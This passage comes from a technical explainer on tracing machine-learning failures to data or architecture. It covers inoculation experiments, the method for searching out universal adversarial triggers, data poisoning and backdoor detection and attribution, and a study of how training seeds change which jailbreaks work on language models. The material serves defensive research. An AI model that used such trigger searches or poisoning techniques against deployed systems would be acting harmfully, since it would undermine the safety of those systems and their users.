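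Neither network improved much on spelling errors. ESIM represents whole words, so a misspelling might look like an unknown word, but a version that also processed each word letter by letter did no better, which suggests a weakness elsewhere in the network. The length mismatch result is less informative for ESIM because its accuracy was only 2.5 points below its original level to begin with.

The sixth set was Adversarial SQuAD, for which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. Fine-tuning the reading model BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by about 7%. A second reading model, QANet, showed the same pattern.

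These four networks date from 2016 to 2018. Researchers have since moved to networks pre-trained on huge amounts of text, so the individual results are weak evidence about current systems. The inferences in the table of outcomes matter more because later researchers have applied them to newer models.

### Recovery by a shortcut

A hundred examples are unlikely to teach a network arithmetic. Liu and colleagues therefore examined the numerical reasoning set and found that three rules, applied in order, label 6,233 of its 7,596 examples correctly, or 82%:

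1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

None of these rules compares two numbers. If the premise says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis says that he has less than 750, the rules give "neutral", although the hypothesis follows from the premise. Such errors are rare in the challenge set, where "neutral" is correct for 95% of the hypotheses that contain either phrase. A network that learned these rules would get a high score on the challenge set and make new mistakes on MultiNLI, which fits the observed conflict.

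Adversarial SQuAD has a simpler shortcut. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can do well by ignoring the last sentence of every paragraph. Jia and Liang had already seen models learn to do this. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, measured the shortcut's effect by shuffling the sentences in each paragraph. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained network, on ordinary Adversarial SQuAD examples, then tested it on both ordinary and shuffled examples.

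| Fine-tuning | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The figures are F1 scores, and TriviaQA is a separate collection of trivia questions. With random examples, the network gained 10.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD but only 4.9 on the shuffled version, so roughly half of the gain depended on sentence order. This is a rough estimate because shuffling also makes a paragraph harder to follow. When Chen and Tanrikulu used larger random samples, the score on the shuffled version levelled off and then fell.

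The last row shows their method, cartographic inoculation. They trained the network on the challenge set for five passes, recorded its score on each example after every pass, and picked the examples whose scores varied most. Fine-tuning on these gave better results on both challenge sets but worse results on TriviaQA. The row also shows why the gap should be measured from the SQuAD score before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scores on SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD were only 0.2 points apart, but 2.7 points of the original 15.3-point gap had disappeared because the network got worse at SQuAD.

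The recoveries on word overlap and negation may also be due to a shortcut. Within each of these sets, every hypothesis ends with the same phrase, so a network could learn to skip it. This would not hurt its accuracy on MultiNLI, where the phrase hardly ever occurs. Testing the fine-tuned network on a different uninformative phrase, such as "and water is wet", would help check for this. A similar doubt applies to *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024), which raised accuracy on entailed pairs with added trigger words from 26% to 90% but retested only with the same triggers.

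Even a real recovery doesn't rule out a fault in the model. A person who has never seen "and true is true" at the end of a sentence isn't misled by it, so a better learner could have handled the phrase after training only on the original data. The failure may require both the gap in the data and a network that generalises poorly, just as most attacks in Case A required both a weak resizer and a weak classifier.

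### Testing on a different distribution

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made the fine-tuning and test examples differ in one controlled way at a time, to separate learning a skill from learning a dataset. They generated hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs from templates and used BERT, an early pre-trained network, which scored 85% on MultiNLI.

One of their sets tested numbers. For instance, a premise that puts three apples on a table entails the hypothesis that the table holds more than two. BERT labelled only 40% of these pairs correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples it seemed to have learned the task, and after 100,000 it was nearly perfect, although its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5%. Under the usual reading of inoculation, these results mean that the original data had a gap.

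Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers and that the model had an inherent weakness, which was the opposite of the first conclusion.

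Their other set tested the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before fine-tuning, BERT labelled nearly every pair "entailment" and classified only 2% of the contradictions correctly. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples raised this to about 90%. BERT also did well on verbs that were not in the fine-tuning data, but when fine-tuned on simple sentences it did less well on complicated ones. Data meant to repair this gap therefore needs varied sentence structures more than varied verbs.

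The conclusion about numbers is disputable. An example about 30 to 49 doesn't show that 72 is more than 65, so BERT could have learned this only from pre-training. If the pre-training text didn't contain the information needed to learn it, the cause could again be a gap in the data, this time in a much larger dataset.

### Fair generalisation tests

Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a failure can be blamed on the model only if the training data were sufficient for the task. They define sufficiency with a simple baseline learner. It is given a tree that divides the problem into steps, and it memorises the result of each step for each input it sees. They call a training set fair if this learner can learn the whole task from it perfectly, which it can do if the set shows every step with every input that the step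 can receive.

There are eight sentences of the form "if A, then B", where A and B are each true or false and B may carry a "not". For a test to be fair, the training data must include "not" applied to true and to false, and "if–then" applied to all four combinations of true and false. Four well-chosen sentences cover these cases, so a test on the other four is fair. By the same standard, fine-tuning on 30 to 49 and testing on 60 to 79 is unfair, unless pre-training supplied the missing comparisons.

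Geiger and colleagues then built a fair but difficult NLI task in an artificial language. In one example, the premise "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails a hypothesis that begins with "no tall kid does not". The language allows more than 10²⁶ premise-hypothesis pairs, and each network trained on 500,000 of them. The networks also received the correct answers for the smaller phrases inside each pair, because the baseline learner needs them too.

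| Network | Training pairs correct | Test pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM, which processes words in sequence | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Tree network, one tree per sentence | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM with attention between the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, both sentences in one tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same with a richer combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

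Guessing would give about 33%. Every network had the same training pairs, so Geiger and colleagues blame the architecture. The first three networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, which loses the phrase-by-phrase comparison the task requires. The fourth uses attention, which lets it match individual words but not build up the comparison step by step. Doubling the size of the vectors made almost no difference.

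This is a cleaner swap than inoculation because the data stay fixed and the task is known to be learnable. But the first column of results shows that the networks failed in different ways. The plain LSTM fitted its training pairs but generalised badly, whereas the LSTM with attention didn't even fit the training pairs, so an optimisation problem is harder to rule out. The two successful networks also had the right tree built into them. None of the networks could use pre-trained word vectors, because the words were artificial, so the result doesn't establish a limit for pre-trained models.

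### Failure to recover

A failed inoculation, like a failed attack, is ambiguous. The model may be unable to learn the task, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak. BERT needed about 10,000 examples before it seemed to succeed with numbers. If Rozen and colleagues had stopped at the 1,000 examples used in the original experiments, they would probably have concluded much earlier, and on poor evidence, that the model was the limit.

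The stopping rule can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues ended fine-tuning once accuracy on the original data had gone five passes without improving. Training on challenge examples is unlikely to improve accuracy on the original data, so this rule may end training before the network has learned the new task.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, matters too. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) inoculated RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained network, with three learning rates, and training did not converge with two of them. Researchers who had tried only those two could easily have mistaken a bad setting for a limit of the model. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by trying several rates and reporting the one with the best challenge score, though choosing by that score makes recovery look slightly better than it is.

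Engineers can check whether the model correctly labels the examples it was fine-tuned on. If it doesn't, they should suspect the optimiser or the number of passes before the architecture. If it does but fails on new examples, they can next try fine-tuning on more varied ones.

### Losses on the original test

The RoBERTa experiments used Wikipedia tables as premises. One table lists the album *Breakfast in America* as 46 minutes long, so it entails a statement giving that length. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues built one challenge set by editing such statements, for example changing 46 minutes to 56. They built another by editing the tables, for example giving the album the 125-minute running time of the film *Bridesmaids*. The second set tests whether the network uses the table or what it learned about the album in pre-training.

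After 300 edited statements, accuracy on statements whose correct label had changed rose from 51.5% to 57.5%, and accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.2%. After 300 edited tables, the corresponding challenge accuracy rose from 44.0% to 52.1%, and ordinary test accuracy fell from 74.9% to 67.3%. They classify both results as conflict and suspect that the network relies on accidental patterns in the original data that don't hold in the challenge data.

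Part of the loss may come from the mix of labels in the fine-tuning data. The edited examples included no neutral statements, and Liu and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning on a skewed set of labels can simply teach a model to favour those labels. In the experiment with edited statements, accuracy on original statements that were entailed or contradicted fell only from 68.9% to 68.4%, so most of the 7.7-point loss on the full test was probably on neutral statements. The skewed labels don't explain the result with edited tables, where accuracy on the entailed and contradicted originals also fell, from 72.0% to 65.6%.

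### Limits relative to pre-training

A pre-trained network starts fine-tuning with what it learned from earlier text, so an apparent limit of the model may disappear with different pre-training. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) applied inoculation to the same table task with both RoBERTa-large and large language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 500 examples of each of five kinds of edit.

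| Edit to the statement | Challenge accuracy before | Challenge accuracy after | Original test after (72.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 57.3% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Negation | 46.9% | 71.9% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 67.2% | 85.4% | 62.1% |
| Places | 70.2% | 86.1% | 55.8% |
| Paraphrase | 67.1% | 66.8% | 73.6% |

The same network, trained on the same original data, hardly improved on typing errors and paraphrases. It improved greatly on the other three, but lost some of its original accuracy in the process. Fine-tuning on place names also raised accuracy on numbers to 84.6%, almost as much as fine-tuning on numbers did. Since fine-tuning on place names can't teach arithmetic, the network probably learned something that the two sets share, such as how the edits tend to change the label.

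With GPT-3.5, a much larger language model, they mostly put the examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Given only a description of the task, GPT-3.5 scored 51% on statements with typing errors and 68% on the same statements without errors. When the prompt also explained typing errors and included worked examples, its score on the misspelt statements rose to 67.6%. So with a better prompt, GPT-3.5 could handle errors that RoBERTa hardly learned to handle. Because its weights didn't change, GPT-3.5 must already have had most of the ability it needed.

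However, worked examples without typing errors had already raised the score to 63%, so the examples with typing errors added less than five points, on a test of only 300 statements. For negation, the score was 69.6% with ordinary worked examples and 64.6% with examples specific to negation. A test of inoculation by prompt needs ordinary examples as a control, to separate the effect of the challenge examples from the benefit of having any examples at all. In separate experiments that changed the models' weights, a mixture of edited examples helped GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral-7B but not Flan-T5-L.

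GPT-3.5 is itself an old model now. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a later technique with a similar name but a different purpose. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that calls for an unwanted trait, so that the trained model shows less of the trait when the instruction is absent.

Engineers who build on a commercial language model usually can't inspect its pre-training text, but they can inspect the data they add. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents GoalCover, a system for finding gaps in that data before fine-tuning. It helps a user break a goal into capabilities and checks how well the dataset covers each one. In a test on financial summaries with Qwen-3-14B, filtering the data this way raised the average score given by a language-model judge from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding synthetic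 examples raised it to 4.20. An engineer can use such a check to find a capability missing from the data without a challenge set, but still has to train the model to find out whether it can acquire that capability.

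## Tracing a failure to learned associations and training examples

Fine-tuning can show that extra data repairs a failure, but not what the model had learned from its original data. To investigate that, researchers first use an optimiser to build an input that causes the failure, and look in it for a pattern that a person can name. The pattern suggests an association the model may have learned, such as "a bee next to coloured balls is a fly". They then test the association on inputs made without an optimiser, because an optimised input may also contain patterns too faint to see, and one of those could be causing the error.

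### Universal trigger words

A universal trigger is a fixed piece of text that pushes a model towards a chosen answer whatever input it accompanies. Because the same text has to work everywhere, it tends to reveal general habits of the model and not quirks of one example. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers against networks trained on SNLI, a collection of premise-hypothesis pairs similar to MultiNLI. They looked for one word to put in front of every hypothesis:

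1. Start with the word "the" in front of each hypothesis in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the wanted label with respect to e, the list of numbers that represents the trigger word in the network, and average it over the batch.
3. For every other word in the vocabulary, represented by e′, estimate the change in the loss as (e′ − e)ᵀ∇ₑL.
4. Try the 40 most promising words on the batch, keep the best one, and return to step 2.

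One of the words the search found was "nobody". Adding it cut the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model labelled 99.43% of them contradictions. The accuracy of a third network, which the search had not used, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

To find out whether the association came from SNLI, Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each hypothesis word with each label:

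PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs whose hypothesis contains a given word are, that word's PMI with "contradiction" is log(0.9/0.333), or about 1. A word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word in SNLI, and all ten of the listed triggers for that label, including "sleeping" and "cats", were in the top 3%. People were asked to write hypotheses for each label, and someone who has to contradict a caption about a man playing football may well write that he is sleeping.

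Wallace and colleagues then reversed the test. They took words with very high PMI, without any search, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is the most convincing, because adding "tv" can hardly turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction. Starting a sentence with "no" or "nobody" could arguably change its meaning, so "entailment" might no longer be the right label.

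This is good evidence that the networks learned the word statistics of SNLI, but the training set stayed the same throughout. A swap would mean balancing "tv" across the three labels, retraining the network and testing the word again.

### Triggers that word statistics don't explain

The same search gave a different result on SQuAD, the reading comprehension dataset to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences. Each trigger was a short string containing a false answer, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and the attack succeeded only if the model gave exactly that answer. Wallace and colleagues tested three versions of each trigger on the reading model BiDAF. The first contained only the false answer, the second added words that often appear next to the answers to such questions and have high pointwise mutual information (PMI), and the third added the words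 found by the search.

| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With optimised words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

The middle column shows results for the best of twenty random choices of words. Even these do little better than the false answer alone, except on "who" questions, so simple word associations explain only part of the attack.

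A further test suggested that the triggers also work because BiDAF looks for text of the type the question word calls for, such as a place for "where", and the trigger supplies it. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. But a person who saw only "where" would also have to guess. With the full question, the "where" trigger succeeded 42.9% of the time, so BiDAF uses the rest of the question to some extent.

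Some triggers suggest no association, which makes it hard to guess what the model learned. Wallace and colleagues barred their search for triggers from using sentiment words, and it found "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting this phrase in front of positive film reviews lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

### Feature-level adversaries and pasted objects

Perturbations of single pixels are even harder to interpret, because most look like noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues avoided this by optimising the internal values of an image generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. Changes to those values tend to appear in the picture as shapes and colours that a person can describe.

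In their patch attack, the generator produces a small square that covers a sixteenth of a photo. The search looks for the change δ to the generator's internal values that minimises

average over x, t and l of L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target label) + R,

where C is the classifier and A pastes the generated square into photo x at position l after a distortion t, such as a rotation. R penalises fine, noisy patterns. Because of the averaging, the square has to work on many photos and in many positions. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 such squares and photographed each beside nine ordinary objects. The classifier, a ResNet50 trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, still gave the target label an average confidence of 0.31.

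When Casper and colleagues used the method to make the classifier mistake bees for flies, the generated squares contained coloured balls. A person could guess from this that the classifier associates a bee near coloured balls with "fly". But the squares might have worked because of a hidden pattern, so Casper and colleagues pasted an ordinary photo of a traffic light, which has coloured circles, into a photo of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original photo "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the altered one "fly" with 97% confidence.

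This copy-paste test is strong evidence about that one photo, because nobody had optimised the traffic light, but it is weaker evidence of a general association. For most of the attacks, the team tried up to ten natural objects on 50 photos and reported the average confidence for the six photos where it rose most. They give no overall success rate and call the evaluation a proof of concept. If pasting any object made the model label 12% of bee photos as flies, an unrelated object would also succeed on about six photos in 50. A firmer test would choose the object on one set of photos, measure its effect on another, and compare it with randomly chosen objects pasted in the same places.

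### Influence estimates and datamodels

The classifier labels a bee as a fly when the image also contains a traffic light, but this finding doesn't identify which of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos led to the mistake. Training-data attribution tries to identify them, usually by estimating how the output would change if some training examples were missing.

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example z without retraining. If the network has n training examples, the loss on a test input x changes by approximately

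(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two gradients show how x and z would each move the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A large positive value means the network would do worse on x without z. The estimate assumes that removing z changes the weights only slightly and that the loss is well behaved near the trained weights, which is often a poor assumption for deep networks.

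A datamodel is slower but relies less on such assumptions. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each one's output on x. They then fit the formula

output(S) ≈ w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples i in S,

where S is the subset. At the photo service, a weight of −0.002 for a certain training photo would mean that including it lowers the altered photo's "knife" score by 0.002 on average. Because the formula only adds up separate effects, it can miss two photos that matter only together.

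Both methods predict what retraining would do, so the decisive test is to remove the suspected examples and retrain. Suppose an estimate attributes the failure to 500 photos of knives on kitchen counters. The engineers retrain the classifier once without those photos and once without 500 other knife photos chosen at random, which serves as the placebo swap. Replayed attacks succeed on 25% of test photos when the suspected photos are removed and on 85% when the random ones are, so the suspected photos account for 60 percentage points of the attack's success. If new attacks against the classifier retrained without the suspected photos still succeed on 80% of test photos, that classifier has some other weakness.

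A removal that changes nothing doesn't clear the suspects, because another 500 photos might teach the same association, as in Case B.

The engineers also have to retrain more than once. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much chance in training affects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. They took small models trained on 25 mixtures of text, with three random seeds for each mixture, and ran the same safety training on two copies of each model with different seeds. They then recorded how often each jailbreak worked in 20 attempts on each of the 150 resulting models.

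| What differs between two models | Average correlation across jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 |
| Seed of the pre-training | 0.811 |
| Mixture of pre-training text | 0.779 |

Changing the pre-training seed altered which jailbreaks worked almost as much as changing the data did. The best of 91 attack templates for one model remained the best for only 27% of models that differed in the pre-training seed. An engineer who removed some text, retrained once and found that a jailbreak no longer worked could therefore easily mistake chance for an effect of removing the text. The results don't show that data is unimportant for safety in general, because a correlation measures whether the same prompts work best on both models. It could stay high even if one data mixture made every jailbreak twice as successful.

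### Tracing an attack back to poisoned data

Attribution is easier when an attacker has planted many similar examples. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces one misclassified input back to the poisoned training data responsible. Shan and colleagues first tried influence functions on a CIFAR-10 network whose attacker had put a yellow square on 10% of the training photos. Precision (the share of blamed photos that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned photos that were blamed) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the fact that poisoned photos act as a group, with each contributing very little.

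Their own method searches for groups:

1. For each training photo, compute the gradient that would move the last layer's weights towards giving every label an equal score, as if the network had learned nothing from the photo.
2. Sort the photos into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the network "unlearn" one cluster by fine-tuning it to give equal scores on those photos while keeping its answers on the rest.
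4. If the attack works at least as well as before, mark the cluster as innocent and set it aside. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Split the remaining photos again, and stop when no further cluster turns out to be innocent.

Step 4 compares the loss for the attacker's label before and after unlearning. In the yellow-square attack, the average loss was 0.09 before unlearning, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the attacker's label, so the clusters are easy to tell apart.

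Precision in this test was 99.5% and recall was 98.9%. With about 5,000 poisoned photos, the method would find roughly 4,945 and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including one with malware files, precision never fell below 98.4% or recall below 96.8%. Some of those attacks used poisoned examples with correct labels.

Unlearning only approximates retraining, but Shan and colleagues actually removed some of the training examples their method missed to check their effect. In one attack on face recognition, which used a pair of glasses as the trigger, the method missed 2.9% of the poisoned photos. These photos had contributed little to the attack. When the researchers removed them and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of poisoned photos at random.

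The method can also recognise some failures that poisoning didn't cause. If unlearning either cluster disrupts the error, neither can be ruled out, and the method stops without attributing the error to any data. Shan and colleagues tested this with PGD and three other evasion attacks on five datasets, and with ordinary mistakes, and it never reported poisoning. For the altered knife photo, the engineers would therefore probably learn that nobody had poisoned their data, but not which photos had caused the classifier to react to stripes.

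Later work extends poison traceback to other settings. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies it where many participants, or clients, train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. Its method, FLForensics, looks for the malicious clients because no one has the whole training set. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb et al., 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features.

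### Recovering a backdoor trigger

Engineers may want to look for a backdoor before anyone has used it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed finding the trigger by optimisation. For each label k, the method searches for a pattern δ and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the photo, by minimising

average over x of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ), k) + λ‖m‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a patch that turns every photo into label k, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the patch small. A backdoor gives the attacker a shortcut to one label, so the patch for that label should be much smaller than the others.

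*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method decides whether a patch is much smaller than the others. The method gives each patch an anomaly index, which is the distance of its size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. Suppose the median patch size at the photo service is 60 pixels and the median distance from it is 6. If the patch for "spoon" covers 12 pixels, its anomaly index is 48/(1.4826 × 6), or about 5.4. A common cut-off is 2, so the method would report a backdoor.

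The method assumes that the trigger works on photos of any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. It can miss a real backdoor when the search gets stuck. False alarms are a more basic problem for assigning blame. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered trigger that worked almost perfectly for a label nobody had poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the recovered trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

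### Backdoors in clean models

Small triggers are common in models that nobody has poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 ordinary models from the internet, most of them for images or text. It found 315 of what it calls natural backdoors, with at least one in every model, whereas Neural Cleanse found 24.

One natural trigger for an ImageNet network was a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, which caused the network to give 93.8% of the 50,000 validation photos the same label. A comparable trigger that an attacker had planted in another network covered 4.6% of the picture. Recovering a small trigger therefore doesn't prove that a network was poisoned.

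The total of 315 includes some doubtful cases, because Tao and colleagues accepted any trigger no larger than its planted counterpart, and some planted triggers are very large. One kind, which blends a photo with a picture of another object, succeeded 99.95% of the time on twenty CIFAR-10 networks, a result the researchers find unsurprising. But small patches also worked on all twenty networks, with success rates from 76% to 96%.

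Researchers studying natural backdoors conclude that these come mainly from the dataset. Triggers they built against three networks also worked on five others that had different architectures but the same training photos, mostly with success rates above 70%. They also varied the architecture and training procedure and found that these mattered less. However, they did not replace the photos, so their evidence falls short of the retraining test.

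Changing the training procedure removed much of the weakness. When Tao and colleagues retrained one CIFAR-10 network on photos with newly generated patches, the success rate of patch triggers fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. This kind of retraining also works on planted backdoors, so its success does not show where a trigger came from.

### Telling poisoning from ordinary training

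Suppose the 12-pixel patch for "spoon" is a yellow square. If an attacker planted it, the company may need to cut off a photo supplier. A mistake could mean accusing an innocent supplier, so the engineers need evidence beyond the patch itself.

Investigators can mix the photo containing the trigger with others and see how the network reacts. STRIP, a defence against backdoors, lays ordinary photos over a suspicious one and checks whether the label stays the same. A planted trigger often keeps the label the same in every mixture, but natural triggers usually don't, probably because they consist of features the network also uses for ordinary photos. In Tao and colleagues' tests of natural patches that work on any photo, STRIP kept its miss rate below 20% on only three of twenty networks. A label that survives the mixing is therefore evidence of poisoning. A label that changes is weaker evidence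 against it, because the backdoor triggered by glasses in Shan and colleagues' experiments is also known to evade STRIP.

The engineers can also train several clean classifiers on photos from sources they trust and run the same search on each. The 12-pixel patch in the original classifier is unremarkable if the clean ones also have 12-pixel triggers for "spoon", but it needs an explanation if their smallest triggers cover 50 pixels. The engineers should also try the yellow square on the clean classifiers, because a planted trigger should have little effect on them.

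The training set holds the most direct evidence. Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for training photos that activate the network's units in much the same way as the recovered trigger. The adapted method found the poisoned photos in the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10 with 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall, but recovered no trigger in the attack with glasses. If the search finds photos, engineers can remove them, retrain with several seeds and test the yellow square again. If the square stops working, and removing the same number of random photos has no such effect, the photos found by the search caused the backdoor.

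Even then, the photos might not be part of an attack. A shop could have supplied hundreds of correctly labelled pictures of spoons with yellow price stickers, and the classifier would learn the same shortcut from them. Photos of knives with yellow squares, mislabelled as "spoon", would be much more suspicious, but correct labels don't rule out an attack. To tell an attack from an accident, the engineers need records of who supplied each photo and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could construct a failure that leads the traceback to an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm the result before the company acts on it.

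## What transfer between models shows about the source

Tao and colleagues attributed natural backdoors to the dataset partly because triggers built against some networks also worked on networks with different architectures trained on the same photos. The same reasoning applies to any adversarial example. If one perturbation fools two classifiers, the vulnerability probably comes from something they share.

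To test the altered knife photo this way, the engineers at the photo service train three comparison classifiers. The first differs from the original only in its random seed, the second has a different architecture, and the third has the same architecture but different training photos.

| Fools the copy with a new seed | Fools the new architecture, same photos | Fools the same architecture, other photos | Main suspect |
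|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Random seed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Architecture |
| Yes | Yes | No | Training photos |
| Yes | No | No | This architecture combined with these photos |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Something all four classifiers share |

The result in the last row is common, and it leaves several possible sources of the weakness. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred even between networks with no training data in common, but both sets of data came from the same larger collection. The weakness could therefore come from how knives generally look in photos rather than from the particular photos the company collected. It could also come from the training procedure, which all four classifiers share.

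A transfer test replays one perturbation on other models, so it only shows what that perturbation exploits. If the altered photo fools no other classifier, the engineers can suspect the training seed, but they can't expect retraining with a new seed to fix the service, because a new search would probably find another perturbation that fools the retrained classifier. They also need to compare success rates over many photos with the rate for random noise of the same size, because a classifier may mislabel some altered photos for unrelated reasons.

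### Splitting a perturbation into three parts

One perturbation can exploit several sources at once. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried to split perturbations into parts that depend on the seed, the architecture and the data. To isolate the seed's part, which they call noise, they used ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random initialisation:

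1. Attack one network to get a perturbation Δx.
2. Attack the average output of the other nine to get a shared perturbation s, in which the quirks of single networks should largely cancel out.
3. Remove from Δx whatever points in the direction of s.

In symbols, the noise part is

Δx − [(Δx · s) / (s · s)] s.

They tested the results on CIFAR-10 photos with an L∞ budget of about 4 on the 0–255 scale. The figures below show the share of photos on which each perturbation fooled a network.

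| Perturbation | Attacked network | The nine others | Five fresh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| Shared | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Noise part | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |

The noise part still worked well on the network it came from, but it fooled fresh networks less than half as often as the original perturbation did. It was about 3.4 times as long as the part that He and colleagues removed, and made up roughly 92% of the perturbation's squared length. Most of the transfer therefore depended on the small part they removed. An engineer who assigned blame by length would attribute almost all of the perturbation to the seed, although the original perturbation fooled networks with other seeds on nearly half of the photos.

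One experiment used four architectures to separate the effect of architecture from that of data. For each architecture, attacking four copies together produced a shared perturbation. Starting from this perturbation, copies of the other three architectures were attacked, and the results were averaged to get the data part. Removing the data part's direction from the shared perturbation left the architecture part. All the networks in the next table are fresh copies.

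| Source architecture | Data part, same architecture | Data part, others | Architecture part, same architecture | Architecture part, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 54.8% | 60.8% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 57.2% | 55.7% | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.5% | 58.3% | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| SENet18 | 54.8% | 63.8% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The architecture part fooled its own architecture more often than the others, by 7 to 19 percentage points. The data part did not consistently fool any one architecture more often than the others. But every network trained on CIFAR-10, so the experiment never varied the data. The "data part" is whatever transfers between four kinds of convolutional network, and its source could also be something these networks share, such as small filters that slide across the picture. Confirming that the photos are responsible would require training copies on other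 photos.

The split is also approximate. It assumes that the parts are at right angles, but subtracting 1.2 times the shared direction separated the attacked network from the others better than subtracting it once, with a gap of 40.6 points instead of 36.1. The noise part fooled fresh copies 29.2% of the time when the experiment used three networks and 20.3% when it used ten, so some of what looks like noise is shared structure that the averaging missed. The networks had also trained for only ten passes over the photos.

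### Transfer between architectures

Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-target relabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. They then compared each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test photos with how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. The adversarial examples transferred more often to architectures that had learned more from the relabelled photos.

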